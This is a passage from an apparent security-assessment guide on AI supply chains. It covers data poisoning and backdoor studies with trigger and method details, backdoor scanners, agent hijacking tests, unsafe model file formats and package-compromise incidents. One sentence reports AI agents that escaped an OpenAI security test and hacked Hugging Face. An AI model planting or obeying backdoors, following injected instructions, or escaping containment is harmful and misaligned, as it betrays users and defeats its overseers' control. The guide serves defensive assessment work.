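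Attackers could also poison training data through website comments. For *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. When they simulated malicious comments, 71.9% survived the conversion of web pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the developer's filters. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13% of pages, which is twice Wikipedia's share of documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training dataset. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final dataset would have to comment on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated software, although some sites would block it. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites and tested only one set of filters.

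### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so they seemed harder to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this by training models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). Each model received about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of data, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

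The AI company Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document. The trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, came next, followed by 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had clearly deteriorated.

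The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, or about one in 620,000. Poisoning 0.1% of the same data would have taken about 155,000 documents of that length.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger appeared. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. A supplier therefore cannot assume that a very large dataset will dilute the effect of a few poisoned documents.

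The study has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that does little damage, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that insert flaws in code or bypass safety rules. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. The researchers also put the poisoned documents straight into the dataset, so they did not test how hard it is for an outsider to get 250 documents past a developer's filters.

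### Harder behaviours and later training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a far more dangerous behaviour and tested whether it survived later training. They pre-trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. One trigger was any file path containing "anthropic", which could occur naturally on the target company's computers, so the attacker would not have to send anything to trigger the backdoor.

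The backdoor survived. The largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts containing such a path, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of punctuation. The agents almost never issued the command without a trigger, and they scored about as well as clean models on ordinary tests. The most effective poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a programmer's note about a routine repair, rather than imitating an agent's conversations. A filter that looks for strange text would therefore probably miss them.

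This attack needed far more documents than the gibberish one. The researchers put 0.1% of the data at about 500,000 documents. In a test on a single model, they used only 2,500 documents with the punctuation trigger, and the agent issued the command for 1.4% of prompts.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues poisoned smaller models to prefer one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault, and then fine-tuned them on clean data. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%. The results may differ because of the behaviour planted, since a mild preference is not much like a specific command. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poison changes during training as well as with size. An assessor should not accept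 later safety training as proof that a backdoor is gone.

The figure of 250 is not a safety threshold either. In Draganov, Dur and colleagues' *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a model secretly instructed to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, wrote short answers to general questions. The researchers removed every answer that visibly referred to the target, but other models still acquired the preference after training on the rest. The percentage of poisoned examples mattered in this attack, as 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Conventional machine learning is vulnerable too. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), a few dozen poisoned recordings were enough to compromise a system that recognises spoken commands, while its accuracy stayed at about 95%.

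### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

Good test scores are weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), agents with a backdoor responded to their triggers more than 94% of the time, but their scores on a standard benchmark fell by less than 1%. Researchers have therefore built scanners that search for unknown triggers.

The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) relies on three common signs of a backdoor. The model attends to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, it tends to repeat the examples that planted the backdoor, and part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. The scanner gets the model to repeat memorised text, then ranks the suspicious phrases in that text. Microsoft reports good results with few false alarms on models of 270 million to 14 billion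 parameters. However, the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) compare the suspect model with one they presume to be clean. They train the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. This can reveal the general subject of a trigger without prior knowledge of it, provided some test prompts come close to that subject. They also searched a backdoored model of their own for the memorised examples that Microsoft's scanner depends on, and found only weak evidence of them.

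Tests for backdoors can also raise false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. The test flagged every backdoor in the study, but at first it also flagged two of six clean models because their developers had used a different training setting. A correction removed both errors, though a buyer may not know how a supplier trained its model.

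Without the model's files, an assessor can only send prompts and watch the outputs. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tried this on six models with backdoors. The better of two methods found a trigger in about 2% of attempts, and on one model, neither method found any. If a supplier reports a clean scan, the assessor should ask which scanner it used and which kinds of backdoor that scanner can find.

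### How training data leak out

Besides membership inference and model inversion, attackers can use extraction, which makes the model reproduce text from its training data. An attacker might type the opening of a standard settlement letter, hoping the model continues with a real client's name and settlement amount. Membership inference reveals only that a particular record was in the training data, but even that can do harm. If the software company trained the model only on divorce cases, confirming that a client's letter was in the data reveals the client's divorce.

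*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that extraction rises sharply as sensitive information appears more often in the fine-tuning data. The number of repetitions at which it rises varies between models, and even between training runs, so no number is safe. At the law firm, bank details at the foot of every letter would be at more risk than a figure that appears once.

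Anyone who can query a model fine-tuned on confidential records may be able to read them. In a filing system, an administrator can give one lawyer access to one client's folder. A model can't be divided this way, because what it learned from every letter is mixed into the same weights, which it uses to answer everyone. A password can control who uses the model, but not which letters influence its answers to each user. If the software company fine-tunes on one firm's letters, everyone at its other customers could potentially extract them, and a stranger who emails the assistant and receives a reply might too. Deleting the letters afterwards does not help, because the trained model still contains what it learned. It is usually safer to keep such records in a retrieval store, where the software can check each user's permissions before it passes a document to the model.

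Poisoning can also make leaks worse. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines attackers who contribute examples to a shared fine-tuning dataset to extract other contributors' data. The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones and tried several filters. Most versions of the filters found none of the poisoned ones.

### What each control can do

**Provenance records** describe where data came from and what happened to them. Google distinguishes these from lineage, which covers the datasets, the changes to them and the resulting models; provenance also covers the computers involved and cryptographic signatures. Provenance records let a developer find every model that used a bad source, though they do not stop poisoning. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends a signed log that people can add to but not rewrite. To test a supplier's records,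 the assessor can pick a training example at random and ask the supplier to trace it to a source, a date and a person.

**Hashes** are short codes that software calculates from a file. If anyone changes the file, its code changes. A matching hash shows that the data are the same as when someone calculated the hash, but an attacker may have poisoned them before then. Hashes work well against the attacker who buys expired domains, if the dataset's compilers calculated them while the original pages were still there, but they can't detect a malicious Wikipedia edit that was already in the published copy. A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the file, though that person may have missed the poisoned data.

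**Quarantine and testing** keep outside data on an isolated computer until someone has checked it. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners recommend scanning the data for malicious content and poisoning before moving it to internal systems. This protects those systems from harmful files and catches obvious errors, but it can only find the kinds of poisoning the tests are designed to detect.

**Filtering** works well against some attacks and badly against others. In the spoken-command study, it removed over 98% of the poisoned recordings in most scenarios and never more than 8% of the good ones. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences against *Phantom Transfer*, and none stopped the attack consistently. Their main filters caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when a filtering model had a full description of the attack. Some filters compare new data with a set of trusted examples,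 which can itself be poisoned. *SAGE* (2026) cites tests of five such defences, all of which failed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. The assessor should ask which attacks the supplier tested its filter against, and who checked the trusted examples.

**Minimisation** means leaving out data the model does not need. It is the surest protection against leaks, because a model cannot reproduce a letter it was not trained on. The software company could write fictional letters, or at least remove names, account numbers and duplicates. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners caution that disguising the data reduces the damage from extraction but does not prevent it. A letter without names may still identify a client by the facts of the case.

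**Differential privacy** limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. In a common method, the training software caps each example's influence and adds random noise as it adjusts the weights. Suppose that two datasets, D and D′, differ by a single record. A training process M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) in S] + δ

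Here P means probability, and δ is a very small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails. The number ε (epsilon) is the "privacy budget", and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, including a record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. If ε is 8, it can make a result up to nearly 3,000 times more likely, so the guarantee is very weak. More noise improves privacy but usually makes the model less accurate.

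An assessor who is told that a developer uses differential privacy also needs to know the values of ε and δ, which training stages they cover and what counts as a record. If each letter is a record and a client appears in 40 letters, the client has much weaker protection than the stated ε suggests. An ε of 0.1 per letter becomes an ε of 4 for all 40 together. Ignoring δ, this means that including the client's letters could change the probability of a given training result by a factor of up to about 55.

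### In-house data and bought models

An assessor can investigate the organisation's own data directly, but knows much less about the data behind a bought model.

| Question | Own data | Open-weight model | Model available only as a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was a particular source in the training data? | Search the data | Read whatever the developer published | Ask the developer |
| Can records leak? | Plant invented records before training, then try to extract them | Try to extract text that might have been in the data | Do the same within the provider's terms; ask for its test results |
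| Is there a backdoor? | Inspect the data; scan the model | Scan the model | Send prompts; ask about the developer's own scans |
| What if a source turns out to be bad? | Remove it and retrain | Replace the model, or wait for a new version | Wait for the developer, or change supplier |

To run the leak test on its own data, the law firm's supplier could invent several clients and add their details to the training data, some once, some ten times and some a hundred times. If the trained model outputs the details that appeared ten times, real details that appear as often are probably at risk too. The supplier should repeat the test after each training run because the results vary between runs.

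The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise buyers to get assurances about a base model's data and sources, and to consider requiring a certificate that the data contain nothing known to be compromised. A developer that never checked the data could truthfully sign such a certificate, so the buyer should also ask how the developer checked and what it found. Some developers will refuse, for commercial reasons, to name their sources. The assessor should record a refusal as unknown, not as a pass, though it does not mean that the data are bad.

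The law firm can expect full answers about the sample letters, because the software company chose them. The firm could refuse to buy unless the company shows that every letter is fictional or that the clients agreed to its use. The firm may have nobody to ask about the web pages used to train the original open-weight model, and no scan can rule out a backdoor. It can still limit what a backdoor could do by removing the assistant's permissions to send and delete mail. A hidden trigger could still corrupt a draft, but the partner would have a chance to catch the problem before sending it.

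## Development: model files, software and the build process

A developer can train a model from scratch, fine-tune an open-weight model or call a model that another company runs. This choice determines how much an assessor can inspect.

| Choice | What the assessor can inspect | What the assessor must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch | Training data, code, settings and weights | Software and hardware from other suppliers |
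| Fine-tune an open-weight model | The downloaded files, the fine-tuning data and every later change | How the original developer trained the model |
| Call a provider's model | Inputs, outputs, the contract and whatever the provider publishes | The weights, the training and the provider's internal controls |

A system that is easier to inspect is not necessarily more secure. A small company that trains its own model may have nobody who knows how to protect the training computers, while a large provider may have a whole security team whose work customers cannot check. Open weights do make an assessor's work easier in one way, because the files stay the same until the operator replaces them, so old test results still apply. With a provider's model, the assessor should ask for a dated version that the provider agrees not to change.

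Suppliers sometimes describe a fine-tuned model as their own. The assessor should therefore ask which weights the training started from, and repeat the question for each earlier model until reaching one that was trained from random weights.

### Country and developer of origin

The publisher of a model is often not its original developer. By March 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face held more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). In November, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that companies can adapt and rename Chinese models and build them into products without disclosing where they came from. The committees are right that renaming is easy, though their report is a political document and they want the US to build an alternative.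 Derivatives usually keep the original's structure and its vocabulary of word fragments, so an assessor can compare the configuration files to check what a supplier says about a model's origin.

The risk from a foreign model depends heavily on who runs it. Suppose the law firm's email assistant used a Chinese model. If the software company called the developer's own service in China, the partner's correspondence would go to servers there, where the developer could keep it and the Chinese authorities might be able to demand it. If the company ran the weights on servers it rented, the developer would receive nothing, because weights are only numbers and can't open a network connection. The model would still have any weakness or backdoor from its training, and a hijacked agent could still send data out through its tools.

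Both kinds of risk also exist with models from other countries. A European firm that uses an American service should ask what the US authorities could demand. Some buyers face laws or contracts that exclude particular developers, regardless of test results.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models and four American ones in September 2025. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past safety training, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US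 models.

CAISI was not a neutral judge, since its announcement quoted the commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Still, the hijacking result matters for a system like the law firm's, where any stranger can send the model text. CAISI ran the weights locally, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* pointed out, so the hijacking rate describes the models themselves, not how DeepSeek's hosted service handles customers' data.

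A newer Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did much better in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026). CAISI hid attacks in emails, calendar events and documents. None of the 31 publicly available attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used software that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models. The closed models had an advantage because CAISI tested them with the safeguards their providers add around the model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers and warned that Z.ai's service might give different results.

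These assessments used different tests, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but they show that "Chinese model" is too broad a category for judging resistance to hijacking. The assessor should find results for the exact model and version, then repeat the attacks on the finished system. CAISI's assessment of the next version, GLM-5.3, published on 17 September, examined the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post from Z.ai's competitor Anthropic. That is a separate risk, because a model that is dangerous when an attacker uses it can still be hard to hijack when a law firm uses it.

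### How loading a model can run code

Some model file formats can contain instructions that the computer carries out, as well as data. The best-known is pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, has long relied on it.

A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding an object. Most steps are harmless, such as "make a list" or "put this number in it". But a step can also tell Python to find a function by name and call it, and the function can be one that runs commands on the computer. An attack could go like this:

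1. The attacker takes a working model and adds a step that downloads and runs a program.
2. The attacker uploads the file to a sharing site under a plausible name.
3. An engineer downloads the file and loads it to try it out.
4. Python follows the steps in order, runs the attacker's program and finishes rebuilding the model.
5. The model works normally, while the attacker's program searches the engineer's computer for passwords.

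The attack succeeds before anyone sends the model a prompt, so testing the model's answers would not reveal it.

Weight-only formats prevent this. A safetensors file contains a short description of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The loading software copies the numbers into memory and has no instructions to follow. New Zealand's NCSC and its partner agencies recommend such formats wherever possible and say they rarely have significant downsides. They also recommend the "weights-only" setting that some software offers for older files. This setting protects less well than a safe format because it relies on the software to refuse every dangerous step. In April 2025, PyTorch's maintainers disclosed a flaw in versions up to 2.5.1 that let attackers run code despite the setting.

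A model distributed as a weight-only file can still be dangerous. Some models need their own Python code, which sits in the same folder and runs if the engineer allows it. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also lists the risk of instructions hidden in a model's metadata, which could end up in its input. Attackers can hide pieces of malware among the weights, although another program then has to reassemble and run them. A safe file format also doesn't protect against a backdoor that the model learned from data.

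Sharing sites scan uploads for malicious code, but attackers have evaded the scanners. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face, in a case it named nullifAI. The attackers had put their code at the start of a pickle file and corrupted the file just after it. Hugging Face's scanner failed on the corrupted file and did not flag it as unsafe. Python would have run the code before reaching the corrupted part, giving the attackers remote control of the computer. The attackers had also compressed the files in an unusual way, so PyTorch's standard loading command could not open them, which reduced the danger to ordinary users. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of the report and improved its scanner.

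Many scanners look for functions on a list of known dangers, so they can miss a dangerous function that isn't on the list. When a supplier reports that a scan found nothing, the assessor should ask whether the scanner read the whole file and what happens to files it cannot read, since the safest rule is to reject them.

### Checking a download

Before the software company fine-tunes a new base model, it can check the download in six steps:

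1. **Confirm the publisher.** The company follows a link from the developer's own website, because attackers register lookalike names. This shows that the account is the developer's, but someone may have stolen the password.
2. **Pin the version.** The company records the identifier of one exact revision, since a publisher can move a label such as "latest" to different files. Everyone at the company then gets the same revision, whether or not it is a good one.
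3. **Compare the hashes.** As with training data, a match rules out only changes made after someone calculated the hashes. If the hashes are on the same site as the files, an intruder could replace both. The sites are targets too. Hugging Face was hacked in July 2026 by AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI security test, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*.
4. **Verify the signature.** The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a tool that lists the hashes of all a model's files and signs the list. A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key or account approved exactly these files. The company must already know which key or account to expect, because an attacker can sign a malicious model with a key of their own.
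5. **Test the model in isolation.** The company loads it on a computer with no passwords or outside connection and records any attempt to open files or contact other machines. A clean result proves only that nothing suspicious happened during the test, since malware can wait.
6. **Enter it in a registry.** New Zealand's NCSC and its partners advise organisations to keep a list of the model versions that they have verified, tested and approved. An entry proves that someone approved the version, but it protects the system only if the deployment software refuses everything else.

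An assessor can test that last condition by changing one byte of an approved model and trying to load it. Nathanson and colleagues did this with a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. Their loader accepted the original file, rejected the altered copy because its hash did not match, and blocked a separate file in an unsafe format. This shows that the checks can work automatically, but the trial was small, covering only one model and two attacks.

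When the company fine-tunes the model or compresses it to run on cheaper hardware, the weights change, and the original developer's hashes and signatures no longer apply. The company therefore has to hash and sign the new weights itself, and customers then depend on the security of its build process.

### From code to release

At most software companies, programmers save their code in a shared repository. A build system then tests the code, packages it and publishes the release. For an AI system, the build system may also start the fine-tuning and attach the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every request. Someone who can change any of these can change the product.

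| Item | What one malicious change could do at the law firm | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Copy every email to an outside address | Repository settings that require a second person's approval |
| Training settings | Add poisoned letters, or turn off a filter | The settings file's history, with names and dates |
| Weights | Replace the approved model with one that has a backdoor | The accounts that can write to the model store |
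| System prompt | Remove the rule against putting bank details in drafts | The approved text, compared with what the live system sends |

Companies may treat system prompts as ordinary text. A product manager who has no access to the code may be able to edit the prompt on a web page, with no review and no record of the old wording. The assessor should apply the same approval rule to prompts as to code.

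It is better to watch an engineer try to release a harmless change without approval than just to ask whether approval is required, because the people who run the repository can often switch that requirement off. The build system should block the change. The assessor can then ask who can override the block, and look at the last few times someone did.

The build system also needs secrets, such as the passwords and digital keys that let it publish a release. These are safest when only the publishing step can read them and they expire within minutes. If the company keeps one permanent key where every program in the build can read it, any of those programs can use it to publish a tampered version of the product.

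To check traceability, the assessor picks the version the law firm is running and asks the company to identify everything that went into it: the code revision, the base model's hash, the letters, the training settings, the prompt and the person who approved the release. A company with good records can do this in minutes. If an engineer has to reconstruct the answer from memory, the company will struggle to find the affected customers when an input turns out to be bad.

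New Zealand's NCSC and its partners go further and recommend reproducible builds, in which a customer builds the product from the developer's instructions and checks that the result has the same hash as the developer's version. This is feasible for much ordinary software but harder for model weights, because training on specialised chips can give slightly different numbers each time, even with the same data and settings. A signed record that the training system writes during training is more practical evidence for models.

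### Reviewing AI-written code

AI-written code should go through the same approval process as any other change, but a programmer with an AI assistant can submit thousands of lines in a day, and a colleague may approve them without reading them. The assessor can check for this by asking for the largest changes of the past month and how long each approval took. Someone who approved 4,000 lines in six minutes did not properly review them.

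Nathanson and colleagues list insecure code and invented resources among the threats from language models. For example, an assistant may write code that installs a nonexistent package. An attacker who notices the invented name can publish malware under that name, and the next programmer who runs the code will install the malware. The company should require separate approval for every new package from someone who checks that it is real and needed.

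If the same assistant writes a feature and its tests, both may contain the same mistake. At the law firm's supplier, a person should write the most important tests, such as the one that checks whether the system can send an email without the partner's approval. The assistant's account should not be able to approve changes or read publishing keys.

### Two compromised packages

AI systems rely on many packages of shared code, which programmers usually install from the Python Package Index (PyPI). In December 2024, attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular library for recognising objects in images. They had proposed a change to the project from a branch, or working copy, whose name contained commands. The project's automated build copied the name into a script and ran the commands. The resulting releases mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. A few days later, the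 attackers published more malicious releases using a stolen key that still worked. An assessor would have exposed the weakness by asking whether a stranger's proposed change could start any program with access to the project's publishing keys.

In March 2026, attackers did more damage with LiteLLM, which lets a program use many providers' models through one interface. The attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code. Datadog Security Labs traced the campaign through Trivy and several other software projects and companies before it reached LiteLLM. In Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer identified three contributing causes:

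- All steps of the build shared one environment, so a compromised program could reach secrets meant for other steps.
- Permanent publishing credentials were available in that environment.
- The company had not pinned Trivy to a particular version, so the build installed the compromised one.

The attackers used the credentials to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. They never changed LiteLLM's public source code, so anyone who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. The published packages contained a program that collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, explained that in version 1.82.8 this program was in a file that runs automatically.

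PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. This figure doesn't measure the number of victims, because one company's build system may download a package many times a day. PyPI estimated that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching whatever version was newest.

The packages were available for about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), but for 2 hours and 32 minutes according to PyPI, which also gives a breakdown of when the first report arrived. PyPI's figure is probably better because PyPI controlled the downloads. An assessor checking whether a supplier was affected should use the even longer window in LiteLLM's advice, which tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package with Python's installer between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC on 24 March to investigate.

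Some companies received LiteLLM only because another package they used depended on it. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made bundle of the software and everything it needs, were unaffected because the developers had pinned its contents. Before the attack, a truthful answer from LiteLLM to this question would have revealed all three causes: "Which programs in your build can read the credentials that publish a release, and have you pinned each program to an exact version?"

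LiteLLM has since begun to separate its tests, security scans and publishing, and to replace permanent credentials with short-lived ones. It also signs its container images. An assessor can ask any supplier for the same measures.

The law firm's software company can protect itself with a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package. A list of versions alone, such as the output of Python's "pip freeze" command, is not a lock file because it omits the hashes. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown" that blocks package releases less than, for example, three days old. A three-day cooldown would have blocked the malicious LiteLLM releases. However, cooldowns delay urgent security fixes, so the company needs a way to let those through.

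### AI bills of materials and the AIRS pilots

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM), or parts list, is most useful after something goes wrong. On 24 March, a company with accurate lists could have searched them for LiteLLM and immediately found the affected systems. But before the news broke, an entry for "LiteLLM 1.82.7" in a complete and correct list would not have warned the company of a problem.

Nathanson and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory found similar limits in three pilot projects. In the first, called Smurf, they designed an AIBOM with ten categories of information, from training data to ethical considerations. Completing the AIBOM did not mean they understood the model's security. Many entries depended on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, and filling in the AIBOM by hand took too much work to repeat for many models.

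In the second pilot, OPAL, they tried the AIBOM on the laboratory's internal AI platform and completed one for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information that was unpublished or impossible to verify. They concluded that a parts list can show what a system contains but not how the parts combine to create a weakness. The law firm's AIBOM could list the model, the wrapper and the mailbox connection without revealing that a stranger's email could lead the model to send confidential documents.

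To improve the questions, the researchers proposed that each one address a particular threat and explain what a good answer looks like and what the reviewer should do with it. They also proposed separate questions for developers and operators, because neither can answer for the other. Their version would accept "Undisclosed by publisher" as an entry, since it is more useful than a guess.

The third pilot produced the AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework, which replaces many written answers with automated tests. It has 41 fields in five categories: the model's identity, the safety of its files, its structure, its behaviour when running and its published test results. The pilot included the loader test on gpt-oss-20b, which gave clear results.

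The behavioural tests were much less convincing. In a trial of 30 items, one test for signs of contaminated training data scored about 0.65, compared with 0.51 for a control, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Nathanson and colleagues recommend using such tests to decide what to investigate, not to approve a model. AIRS also leaves out tools, retrieval and agents, so it would not cover the path from the partner's inbox to an outgoing email.

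The two common formats for exchanging these lists are SPDX and CycloneDX. When the researchers examined SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 in October 2025, neither had dedicated fields for the results of file-safety checks or behavioural tests. A supplier can therefore provide a valid AIBOM that omits the most useful evidence. The law firm should ask for that evidence as an attachment, with a date and the hash of the model that the supplier tested, and check that the hash matches the model the firm is running.

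## Hosting: where the system runs and who runs it

Even after the law firm confirms that its assistant uses the right model, the partner's email still passes through other companies' computers. Those companies may be able to read it, keep it or hand it to a government, and somebody has to repair the software there when a flaw comes to light. There are five common arrangements:

- **A finished service** is a complete product that the customer signs in to, such as ChatGPT Enterprise.
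- **A provider's model interface**, or API, takes requests from an application that the operator built and returns the model's output.
- **A cloud-managed model** runs on a cloud company's service, though another company may have developed it. Amazon Bedrock, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, works this way.
- **Self-run weights on rented machines** give the operator control of the model and its software, while a cloud company owns the hardware.
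- **Self-run weights on the operator's own machines** may be in a server room, or on a laptop or phone.

The table gives the usual answers for each, though contracts and settings can change many of them.

| Question | Finished service | Provider's model interface | Cloud-managed model | Self-run, rented machines | Self-run, own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see prompts and outputs? | The supplier, and any model or cloud provider behind it | The provider, often only through restricted review | The cloud company; the model's developer under some terms | The operator; in principle, the cloud company | The operator |
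| How long do copies last? | Often until the user deletes them | Often 30 days; longer for some features | From no time to 30 days or more, depending on the model | As long as the operator keeps logs and backups | As long as the operator keeps logs and backups |
| Does anyone train models on them? | Usually not on business plans; possibly on consumer plans | Usually only if the customer agrees | Usually only if the customer agrees | Only if the operator does | Only if the operator does |
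| Which countries' laws matter most? | Those of the supplier, its providers and their servers | Those of the provider and its servers | Those of the cloud company, the model's developer and the servers | Those of the cloud company and the servers | Those of the operator and the machines |
| Who patches? | The supplier | The provider; the operator patches its own application | The cloud company; the operator patches its own application | The operator, except for the hardware and the cloud company's own software | The operator |
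| What stops if the provider fails? | The whole product | Every feature that needs the model | Every feature that needs the model | The servers, until the operator moves the weights elsewhere | Nothing immediately |

The email assistant fits two columns because the law firm buys it as a finished service, while the software company runs the weights on rented machines. The firm therefore needs the answers from both columns. The software company may truthfully say "We run our own model," but the firm would still need to know what the company's engineers can read in the logs. The cloud company could also read the machines' memory unless special hardware prevents it, which is called confidential computing and is covered in the next section.

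### How long providers keep prompts

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API requests for up to 30 days to look for abuse, or longer if the law requires it. It does not train models on API data unless the customer opts in. Data stored by some features, such as uploaded files and saved conversations, remains until the customer deletes it.

Customers can apply for "zero data retention", which keeps their prompts and outputs out of the abuse logs, but some features still store data. If the law firm's supplier used OpenAI's API with zero retention, the text of an ordinary request might remain only in an encrypted cache for up to 24 hours, but a contract uploaded as a file would remain until someone deleted it. The assessor should ask which features the application uses, then look up how each one retains data.

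Retention can also depend on the model. In June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models on every platform that offers them. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks are visible only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. By default, no employee can read the stored text. If software flags it, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and each access is recorded in a log that they cannot alter.

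Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that this rule overrode zero-retention agreements that customers had already signed. The details changed within months. At first, AWS required Bedrock customers to permit data sharing with Anthropic if they wanted to use Claude Fable 5. By November, according to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS kept the data for up to 30 days and could have its own staff review them, but did not share them with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Covered Models* also offers eligible customers temporary zero retention for some of these models, though Anthropic may withdraw this option.

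OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a different approach, which OpenAI was testing with early customers in August. Automated software looks for patterns of misuse in data stored on the customer's own infrastructure, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI may still exclude particular models from zero retention for particular customers, with written notice. A supplier that promises zero retention therefore needs to name the models covered, and the assessor has to check again when the supplier changes models.

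A technical setting that prevents data retention is better evidence than a promise not to retain data. On Bedrock, an administrator can set retention to "none" and stop anyone in the organisation from changing it. Requests to models that require retention then fail. The setting applies to one geographic region at a time, so the assessor should check it in every region the application can use.

### Location and jurisdiction

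A supplier's promise that "your data stay in the UK" may cover only storage. OpenAI offers storage in ten regions, including the UK, but it offers processing within the region only in the US, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. A British customer's prompts may therefore go abroad for processing and temporary storage. OpenAI's commitment does not cover account details or usage statistics. The assessor should ask separately where the supplier stores data, where the model processes them and from which countries support staff can open them.

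A government's legal power to obtain data can depend on who controls the data as well as where the servers are. US law, for example, can require American companies to hand over data they control on servers abroad. A lawyer needs to judge how this affects a particular client's documents.

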